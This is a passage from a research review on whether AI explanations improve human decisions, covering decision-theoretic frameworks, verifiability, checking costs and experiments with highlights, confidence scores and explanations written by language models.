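Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have the disease. A physician who knows nothing else should order no biopsies, which scores 0.50 per patient. Now suppose that X-rays divide the patients into 40 suspicious cases, of whom 32 are ill, and 60 clear cases, of whom 8 are ill. Ordering biopsies only for the suspicious group scores 32 points for that group and 30 for the rest. The average is then 0.62 per patient, so the X-rays add 0.12 per patient.

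Guo and colleagues call this difference the theoretic value of explanation, the most that an explanation could add for someone who would otherwise ignore the individual case. It depends only on the decision, not on the explanation. If X-rays hardly ever changed the best action, the value would be close to zero and there would be no point in testing explanations of an X-ray model on physicians.

Physicians already learn something from the X-rays unaided, and the human-complementary value subtracts this by replacing R_∅ with R_A, the best expected score for someone who sees only what the physician decided without the explanation. The behavioural value is people's average score in an experiment when they have the explanation, minus their average score when they don't. In the invented example, suppose that physicians order 50 biopsies unaided, that 30 of those patients are ill, and that an explanation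 raises the physicians' average score to 0.57.

| Value of the explanation | Calculation | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| theoretic | R_X − R_∅ | 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 |
| human-complementary | R_X − R_A | 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07 |
| behavioural | score with it − score without it | 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02 |

The explanation produced a gain of 0.02 out of a possible 0.07. An experiment alone would show the 0.02 but not whether the explanation was poor or the physicians had little left to gain.

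Guo and colleagues also ran the calculation on real hospital records and chest X-rays, and again got a theoretic value of about 0.12. The "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, not from physicians. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so these simulated decisions were almost useless for telling who was ill. Real physicians would presumably do better, so the example illustrates the method but provides little evidence about medicine.

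### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The framework has a surprising consequence. Suppose the reader has the case x and the model's prediction ŷ, and software computes the explanation z from those two. An ideal reasoner could already have worked out z, so seeing it leaves the probability of every state unchanged:

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

An explanation that leaves the probabilities unchanged also leaves the best action and the expected score unchanged. Guo and colleagues prove this using a theorem on comparing sources of information that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Such an explanation can therefore help only by compensating for human limits, such as a nurse reading quickly, forgetting things or misjudging how much a symptom matters.

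The proof does not rule out useful explanations. By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has everything the model had gains nothing from the prediction either, yet predictions can clearly help real people. The proof does show that anyone who offers an explanation of this type is claiming that its readers have some limit the explanation can help them overcome, and should be able to name that limit.

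The ideal reasoner knows the joint distribution of cases and outcomes. In triage, this means knowing, for every possible note, what share of patients with that note turn out to be seriously ill. Nobody knows this for text, because almost every note or transcript is unique. With only one outcome per text, the ideal reasoner would seem to be right every time, so Guo and colleagues first group similar texts and calculate R_X for the groups. They acknowledge that a person who reads the full text might then beat the supposed maximum, and they recommend that experiments show participants the grouped version. That seems hard to do with the transcript of a hearing.

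They also describe what explanations could do for less than ideal reasoners. A reader who has missed a detail of the case may notice it when it is highlighted. One who understands the case but chooses carelessly may use the explanation to judge whether to adopt the model's answer. But a reader who doesn't know how cases, predictions and outcomes are related cannot judge an explanation. It helps such a reader only if it contains direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is right. Many lay users are close to that position. For example, a patient who sees "no pain" highlighted learns little without knowing what the absence of pain implies.

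The proof also assumes that the explanation contains only information from the case file, but retrieved evidence often comes from outside it. If a search tool finds an old record showing that the patient has diabetes, even an ideal reasoner learns something new about the patient. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a guideline passage stating that diabetes can mask the pain of a heart attack, because it already knows such regularities. A tired or inexperienced nurse may not, and for her the passage could be more useful than any highlight.

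People may also have information that the model lacks. The nurse can see that the patient is sweating even if nobody typed it in. Guo and colleagues test for such private information by adding people's own decisions to the model's inputs and checking whether the ideal score improves. If it does, they raise the upper limit. When people have private information, an explanation can help by showing what information the model did not use.

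Guo and colleagues used the framework to re-analyse two published experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without help they did poorly, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value an ideal reasoner could extract. Highlighting words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were marked. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. These explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own judgements already contained. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot without explanations would have revealed this in advance.

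### Explanations as something to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer without redoing the whole task.

The analogy comes from computer science, where some problems are slow to solve but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. The finished colouring is a certificate, a piece of information that proves the answer to anyone who inspects it. A path drawn through a maze works in the same way, since tracing it takes much less effort than finding it.

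Whether a highlight in a text can serve as a certificate for a model's answer depends on the question. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the model answers "Ulm", a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm it. But if the question is whether a film review is positive, highlights on "wowed me" and "engaging" are not enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. To check the answer, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the original task.

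Highlights might still show that the model has gone wrong, for example by relying on a mark outside the lung in a cancer scan. Fok and Weld explain why this seldom helps. A model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, as with the film review. It can also be right for bad reasons, and a reader who rejects its answer because of them is rejecting a correct answer. Even a reader who correctly spots a flaw must still solve the problem from scratch.

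An explanation often lets people check an answer only in part. A path can prove that a maze has a solution, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the path to one exit proves little, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need the shortest path to each. They also expect that a path with the last 10% missing would still be useful. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) offers some support for this. In its two experiments, 264 people looked for shortest paths and 210 corrected short texts, and partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. But the gaps were meant to make people think, so the reduction may not have come from making answers easier to check.

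The potential gain from verification follows from the formula for team accuracy. A person who can tell for certain whether the model is right accepts every correct answer and works out the other cases alone, so the agreement rate is 100% and the recovery rate equals the person's own accuracy. In an example from Fok and Weld, a model is right 10% of the time and a person 80% of the time, so together they reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. For the hypothetical Nevada referee, who is right in 85% of appeals and has a model that is right in 90%, team accuracy would be 98.5%. That figure is optimistic because the appeals the model gets wrong are probably harder than average for her too.

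Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments, all of which fit it. In the five tasks where they judged that explanations allowed verification, the person and model together did better than either alone. These tasks were a maze, a trivia game, questions answered from Wikipedia and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the team did not outperform both the person and the model. It did in the remaining three, one of which used law school admission questions, but so did teams given only predictions and confidence scores, without explanations.

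The perfect match is weaker evidence than it appears. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. The successful tasks also differ from the others in ways besides their explanations, because they resemble puzzles and quizzes with definite answers. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. The table counts the fake hotel reviews as a failure, although highlights raised people's accuracy in the re-analysis.

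Guo and colleagues dispute the theory itself. They argue that an explanation can help without verifying the answer if it leads people to make better use of what they know. For example, an explanation that makes a model look unreliable for elderly patients doesn't verify any diagnosis, but it may prompt a physician to rely on her own examination. On this view, verification is only one way an explanation can help, though it is the easiest to recognise in advance.

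### Faithfulness for one decision and for many

If an explanation's value lies in helping people verify the model's answer, it need not describe how the model reached that answer. Fok and Weld call such faithfulness to the model's reasoning "largely irrelevant" to performance on a single decision. People often solve a problem by intuition and construct an argument afterwards. Anyone can check that argument, even though it misdescribes how the solution was found.

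Rudin disagrees, because users cannot tell when an unfaithful explanation is wrong. Fok and Weld reply that experiments comparing interpretable models with models explained afterwards have found no significant difference in how well people decide. This only partly answers Rudin, because most of the explanations in such experiments didn't allow verification, so neither kind had much chance to help.

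Whether an explanation needs to be faithful to how the model reached its answer depends on whether the decision-maker can check that answer. If an explanation cites testimony on page 14 of a transcript, a referee can look it up, and the testimony is equally good evidence whether or not it influenced the model. A judge estimating whether a defendant will reoffend can't verify the answer, because nothing in the file can settle the question. An explanation can then expose only a defect in how the model reached its answer, such as dependence on an irrelevant detail, and it can do that reliably only if it is faithful.

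Faithfulness also matters more when people learn from many cases. A referee who reads in draft after draft that the model considered the claimant's testimony will come to trust the model on disputed facts. If the model actually follows the employer's form, her trust is misplaced, and she will still rely on it in appeals she has no time to check. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand a model's abilities better over time, and that they are useful for debugging and audits. The same people use high-stakes tools every day, so Fok and Weld's claim about isolated decisions covers a fairly special case.

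### The price of checking

An explanation that lets people verify a model's answer helps only if they use it to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit, often unconsciously. This would explain why explanations have so often failed to reduce overreliance. If following a written argument takes as much work as answering the question, people either accept the model's answer without checking it or ignore the model.

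The arithmetic is simple when a check catches every error and leads to the right answer:

value of checking = error rate × loss per error

Suppose a referee's model is wrong in 20% of appeals, and each error that gets through does harm she counts as equal to 50 minutes of her time. A perfect check is then worth 0.20 × 50 = 10 minutes per appeal. If checking takes 20 minutes because she has to reread the transcript, she does better to skip it. If the draft cites the decisive page and checking takes 3 minutes, she does better to check. Now suppose the department buys a model that is wrong in only 2% of appeals. The check is worth 0.02 × 50 = 1 minute, so she does better to skip even the 3-minute check.

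No wrong rulings got through with the old model and the cheap check, but 2 in 100 do with the better model. Claimants are therefore worse off, even though the referee's average cost per appeal has fallen from 3 to 1. The calculation counts only her own loss. If it also counted the income lost by a wrongly refused claimant, and the loss per error rose to 2,000, a check would be worth 40 even with the better model, and she should reread the transcript. A department that wants its referees to keep checking an accurate tool therefore has to make errors matter to them or make checking almost free.

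Real checks are imperfect. Suppose this one catches half the errors but also leads the referee to overturn 5% of correct drafts. With the old model, the check's value falls to 50 × (0.20 × 0.50 − 0.80 × 0.05) = 3, which just offsets the time it takes. With the better model, its value is about −2, so the check does harm even if it takes no time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested answers that were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy people reached on their own in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

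The drawn path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where it saved the most work, but not in mazes of 25 by 25 or in mazes of 10 by 10, which people could easily solve alone. An exploratory analysis found that accuracy also rose in the 50 by 50 mazes. When participants got the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), they accepted more wrong answers than with the drawing, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

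As predicted, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit payment for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.

The results support the general account, but mazes make explanations look more useful than they would be for text. Every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible error, whereas a text model can support a wrong answer with a fluent, plausible paragraph. The written directions are the closest equivalent to such a paragraph, and they didn't help. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the stakes were low and that no participants were professionals. Higher stakes should encourage checking, but professionals often have less time. In one study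 the paper cites, clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

### Evidence for and against each option

The accounts so far assume that the model recommends an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes dropping the recommendation. He compares two friends called Bluster and Prudence. Bluster announces the right decision and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and points out what counts for and against it. Current tools resemble Bluster. Miller calls the approach that resembles Prudence "evaluative AI".

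In his sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can ask for the same lists for the other diagnoses before deciding. A similar tool for the Nevada referee would put the employer's form on one side and the testimony about the manager on the other, with page numbers for both.

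Miller argues that this approach matches how experts think. They quickly form a few hypotheses and then look for evidence about each, while a recommendation tends to fix their attention on one. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. He recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions where the person is accountable and has time. He concedes that it takes more effort and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well.

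Two experiments with lay people disagree about whether it works. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked participants to classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features, such as age and location. They measured how strongly each feature x supports an option h with a standard quantity, the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

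A feature that is three times as common among expensive houses as among others has a positive weight and counts in favour of "high", while one that is less common among them counts against it. Participants who saw the evidence for all three options, with no recommendation, decided more accurately and relied less on wrong predictions than those who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it. However, the group without a recommendation also rejected or missed slightly more correct predictions.

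In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. He scored them by average squared error, where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. People who could open evidence for and against scored 0.230, the worst of five groups. Those with no help scored 0.200 and those with only a recommendation scored 0.173, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Only 62.6% of those who had to click to see the evidence opened both sides every time.

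That last figure may explain part of the disagreement, because Le and colleagues displayed some evidence by default, while Kornowicz made participants ask for it. By the cost-benefit account, even the effort of a click will deter some people. Neither experiment used text or tested the professionals Miller had in mind.

Withholding the recommendation is also likely to lower the agreement rate, because a person who never sees the model's answer can't simply adopt it when it is right. This lost agreement does more harm as models improve. The proposal therefore makes most sense where the model is not clearly better than the person, or where the person knows things about the case that the model does not.

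## Early experiments with highlighted words and short rationales

Before chatbots, most text models sorted documents into categories or looked up answers. Researchers tested simple explanations of these models, using highlighted words, a retrieved passage, or a sentence or two of argument. Most participants were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The early results looked encouraging until researchers noticed that much of the gain came from people agreeing with the model more often.

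### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The collection had 1,600 reviews, half from TripAdvisor and half invented by crowdworkers. A simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight got 87% of unseen reviews right. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

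| What participants saw with the review | Correct |
|---|---|
| nothing | 51.1% |
| the model's answer | 61.9% |
| the answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| the answer and highlights | 72.5% |
| the answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without the model's answer raised participants' accuracy only slightly above chance. With the answer, highlights seemed to help a lot, but one sentence about the model's accuracy helped about as much. Participants followed the model in 78.7% of cases when they saw real highlights and in 73.4% when the highlighted words were random. Both rates were higher than when they saw the answer alone. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy in their re-analysis.

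Participants did not understand statements about accuracy much better. Lai and Tan told some participants, falsely, that the model was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. These participants still followed the model more than those who were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

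### When the model is the better judge

Lai and Tan's participants could hardly do better than guess on their own. Suppose that people follow the model in 78.7% of cases, as the group with highlights did, but have no idea which of its answers are wrong. They are right when they follow a correct answer and when they reject a wrong one:

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

This blind agreement would give 71.2% accuracy, and the group scored 72.5%. Almost all of the group's accuracy can therefore come from following the model often, and very little from noticing its mistakes.

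The problem is general. Let h be a person's accuracy alone, m the model's accuracy, and w the share of cases in which the person adopts the model's answer without examining it. If those cases are no harder or easier than the rest, then

accuracy = h + w × (m − h)

When the model is much more accurate than the person (m is much higher than h), anything that makes people follow it more often (raises w) raises their accuracy, even random highlighting. The model would still have done better without the person. When m equals h, blind agreement doesn't change accuracy, and people can gain only by choosing well when to follow the model.

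*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a common flaw in earlier research on explanations. It listed eight tasks on which explanations had raised people's accuracy, including spotting fake reviews and predicting loan defaults and house prices. In seven of them, the model alone had beaten the person and model together. The eighth was a quiz for which the paper had no exact figure for the model's accuracy, but the model was known to beat top players.

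They therefore selected questions on which the model and people were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, which Cohen and colleagues used again in 2026. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. More than 1,600 people signed up, and each version of each task ended with about 100 participants. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlights made with LIME or chosen by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences based on a test preparation book.

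People working alone got 82% of the beer reviews right. They got 89% right when they saw the model's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights. On all three tasks, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but no kind of explanation significantly improved on the confidence score. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

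For book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most people found those reviews easy on their own, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from the model's obvious mistakes to rely on it less. The researchers also showed highlights for the opposite answer whenever the model's confidence was low. Participants followed the model less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

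### Confidence scores as the fair comparison

Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a confidence score because most classifiers can produce one, and because users can already take a low score as a warning that the answer may be wrong. If researchers compare an explanation with an answer alone, they may credit the explanation with a benefit that the score would also have provided. The score must be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers marked "80%" are correct. Raw scores from neural networks often aren't calibrated, so Bansal and colleagues adjusted them first.

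*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared spoken and visual explanations of a model's answers. The model answered factual questions from Wikipedia, and participants accepted or rejected each answer. The experiment had seven versions, with 75 crowdworkers and 40 questions per person, and the model was right on half the questions. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

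People who only heard the answer judged it correctly 57.2% of the time. Adding a spoken confidence score raised this to 68.1%, and also adding a sentence of evidence and the title of its source article raised it to 75.6%. Confidence alone accounts for 10.9 points of the 18.4-point gain, leaving 7.5 for the evidence. The evidence therefore had a clear benefit, which highlights did not have on the beer reviews. González and colleagues suggest that the evidence helped because it gave people information they didn't have, whereas highlights mark words already in front of them. Fok and Weld count this task among the few where an explanation lets people verify the answer.

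It also mattered whether participants read or heard the evidence. Those who read a whole paragraph judged 77.6% of answers correctly, compared with 70.4% for those who listened to the same paragraph. The listeners' result was not a significant improvement over confidence alone.

Three features of the design limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The researchers removed questions where the model was right but the passage failed to support its answer, which biases the results in favour of the passages. They tested confidence scores only in speech, so there is no equivalent figure for readers. Participants who rejected a wrong answer did not have to supply the right one, so the experiment did not measure the recovery rate.

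Even with a written paragraph, people accepted 30% of the wrong answers. In most of the errors that González and colleagues examined, the passage looked relevant but did not answer the question. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the model answered Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar. Another 30% to 35% of errors involved passages that shared words with the question. For example, the model answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams, citing a sentence that gives 30 as the total for two leagues and 15 for each. Many participants accepted this answer even though the cited sentence contradicted it.

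A model's confidence score is a demanding comparison for an explanation only when the score helps indicate whether the model is right. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between confidence and accuracy in a model that checked claims about contracts, so beating that model's confidence score would be little evidence that an explanation is useful.

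### Experts and novices at a quiz

Most of these experiments used only crowdworkers, but Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, also recruited people who knew the task well. In the trivia game Quizbowl, players see a question word by word, with the hardest clues first, and can interrupt to answer. They gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for interrupting with a wrong one. Players in the experiment saw a ranked list of the model's guesses with scores, highlights in the question, and passages from similar documents, separately or in combination. The analysis covered 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 600 from 30 crowdworkers.

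Enthusiasts benefited most from highlights and novices from passages. With help, novices interrupted about as early as enthusiasts but were right less often, because they also followed the model's bad guesses. Enthusiasts were better at ignoring these, though they could be too sceptical. Three of them rejected the correct answer, Copernicus, after reading in a passage that the preface to his book "was not actually by him", even though the question was about the book and not who wrote its preface.

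Feng and Boyd-Graber report the effects as regression coefficients, not as percentages of correct answers. Later researchers disagree about what the experiment showed. Fok and Weld count it as a case of complementary performance, while Bansal and colleagues list it among the studies where the model was better.

### What readers see in a highlight

Highlights may fail partly because people misread them. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences in which some words were coloured more strongly than others. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so any pattern in the ratings that the colour didn't explain had to come from the readers.

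Colour had by far the strongest effect, as it should. But people also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured box. They gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, apparently mixing their own opinion of the sentence with the model's output. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Ratings also depended on the length of the sentence and on how many sentences the person had already seen.

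The effect of word length appeared again among 25 German speakers judging a fact-checking model, and among 60 people who saw scores from a real method, integrated gradients. A nurse reading the triage note might therefore underrate a strongly coloured "no" because it is short. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect.

People can also see a justification in words highlighted at random. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, showed 56 people ten reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative. Five reviews had the words that most influenced the model highlighted, and the other five had random words highlighted. Participants judged whether the highlighted words supported the classification. On average, they accepted 4.0 of the five real explanations and 2.6 of the five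 random ones. The survey was small and measured only agreement with highlights, but it suggests why random colours raised trust in the hotel experiment.

### Simplified tasks and user ratings

Researchers often ask people to predict the model's answer or to rate its explanations instead of testing real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these shortcuts give the same results as testing real decisions. The study used photographs of meals, not text, and a simulated AI system that judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the system had recognised.

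In the simplified version, 183 people predicted what the system would answer. They did equally well with both explanations, and 62% said they would prefer the system that showed similar meals. In the real version, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Most of those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more. Yet when the system was wrong, participants got 63% of answers right with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients. The simplified task did not reveal this difference, and a developer who followed users' preferences in the real task would have chosen the explanation that left them worse at catching errors.

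Buçinca and colleagues think the simplified task changes behaviour because people have to study the system's explanation to predict what it will do, but can ignore the explanation when making a decision. Eleven people who thought aloud while making the real decisions gave opinions closer to those from the simplified task, which fits this account.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found a similar gap between opinion and performance with text. In the study, 136 people checked answers to questions about short passages, with explanations from people, highlighting methods or ChatGPT. Half the answers were wrong. Participants found highlights made by people more helpful than those made by machines, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. Those who trusted the model more and liked the explanations more tended to do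 worse. Distrust helps when half the answers are wrong, so this correlation might be weaker with a more accurate model. The groups were also small, some with as few as 15 people.

### Pooled results

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) combined the results of multiple experiments to estimate the average effect of explanations on people's performance. According to Pafla and colleagues, only nine studies out of hundreds of papers met their criteria. Adding explanations to a model's answers had no significant effect on performance compared with showing the answers alone.

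In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, some of which tested several conditions and so produced several comparisons. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed the result.

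These averages combine results for text with results for images, tables of figures and other material, and there is little research on text. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found eight earlier studies in which people made decisions with a text model and its explanations, and not all of them compared explanations with confidence scores. They also reviewed 53 English text datasets built for research on explanations and judged 17 realistic and difficult enough to test how people rely on a model. Only four of those 17 also involved more than minor risks and had no quality problems.

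## Experiments with lay people and explanations written by language models

A language model can write a readable argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) described the effect on readers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Crowdworkers, 16 in each version of the experiment, checked factual claims using either search results or a model's explanation of why the claim was true or false. Those who read explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they followed the explanation too often when it was wrong. Showing readers arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but they did not significantly outperform people with search results. The models tested are long out of date, but researchers are still comparing model-written explanations with the documents behind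 them.

### Fact-checking with the documents on the same screen

For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 crowdworkers, who each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. A mid-sized open model labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. The model's verdict was correct for half the claims. Participants could open either of the two documents the verdict was based on with one click. They then chose whether to use the verdict or "do more research" before releasing an assessment. They had five minutes for each claim.

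One group read an explanation of the verdict. A second group read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, made with CLUE, which points out agreements and conflicts between passages. The third group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The model's verdict was "false", with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation traced the claim to a misquotation and gave the original statement, that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years. The uncertainty explanation listed pairs of phrases. It cited a headline as a reason for more certainty and then part of the same headline as a reason for less. One participant complained that some of these explanations were contradictory and confused.

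| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| none | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| all participants | 73.4% | 35.7% | 64% |

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. People who had an explanation opened fewer documents than those without one and judged the verdicts about as well, so the explanations may have saved them some reading. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document.

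Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence has "powerful effects". Their experiment cannot show this, because every group had the documents. Sun, who worked on the study, later described it more cautiously, writing only that accessible evidence can have significant implications.

The result is also limited because participants could not choose "do more research" as an answer, so the experiment did not measure the recovery rate. In a pilot, the researchers had asked people to judge whether each claim was true, but people read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers therefore changed the question and added the time limit.

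The certainty scores didn't help either. Warren and colleagues selected the claims so that the model was right equally often at high and low certainty, but participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

### Links that most people never open

Most chatbots link to their sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how 308 US adults used such links when answering difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw prepared responses from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. A response could include an explanatory paragraph, three links, both or neither. Every question had two possible answers, so participants who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. The results show how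 often participants agreed with Theta and how often they rejected its wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the assistant more often whether it was right or wrong, while links raised both rates. Yet participants clicked a link in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may reflect who they were rather than what they read.

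The low recovery rates partly reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. As a result, the assistant's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. When the assistant gave no explanation or links, participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones (78.2% against 67.2%).

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. The one defending "yes" for Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million, roughly half of the 430 million or so it gave for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted most of these answers, even though they needed only the numbers in the explanation to correct them.

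Warren and colleagues' participants were far more willing to look at sources. They didn't have to leave the page, and the explanations referred to the documents by number. They were also playing the part of someone who publishes fact-checks, which may have made them more careful. Being watched also seems to make people open sources more often. In a preliminary study where 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher, Kim and colleagues recorded a source-click rate of 63.8%, far above the rate in their online experiment. Neither experiment shows how often people open sources in everyday use, and people who open a document may not read it.

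### Source text compared with prose

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of help. They asked 162 people to check information that a language model had extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had planted errors in an average of 30% of the answers by asking the model for plausible mistakes. For an article about protecting a Scottish bird, for example, the false location was Alberta, Canada.

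One group could read the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search had matched to the answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer. On average, the groups took 45.8, 33.0 and 25.4 seconds, respectively, to make a correct judgement. Their overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

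The similar totals conceal very different mistakes. The three groups accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers, and these figures make it possible to estimate how often each group was right about right and wrong answers. Let c be the share of right answers that people accepted and r the share of wrong answers that they rejected:

accuracy = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × r

acceptance = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × (1 − r)

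| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (c) | Wrong answers rejected (r) |
|---|---|---|
| full article | 91% | 74% |
| three passages | 84% | 81% |
| explanation | 98% | 41% |

Readers of explanations missed well over half of the errors, mainly in answers that were lists or summaries. They did about as well as the other participants on simple facts such as a location. People with passages, by contrast, rejected about one right answer in six, perhaps because the passages didn't always contain the confirmation they were looking for.

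This was a hard test for written explanations because the group that received them could not see the article. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer, but they had actually asked the model to justify it. Even so, the model sometimes produced reasons against a wrong answer. Many products also show a paragraph of reasons without the source, and the participants' ratings suggest why that is risky. The group with explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but it trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

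Together with Warren and colleagues' result, this suggests that written explanations do the most harm when they replace the source. An explanation did not measurably increase overreliance when people could also easily open the documents.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

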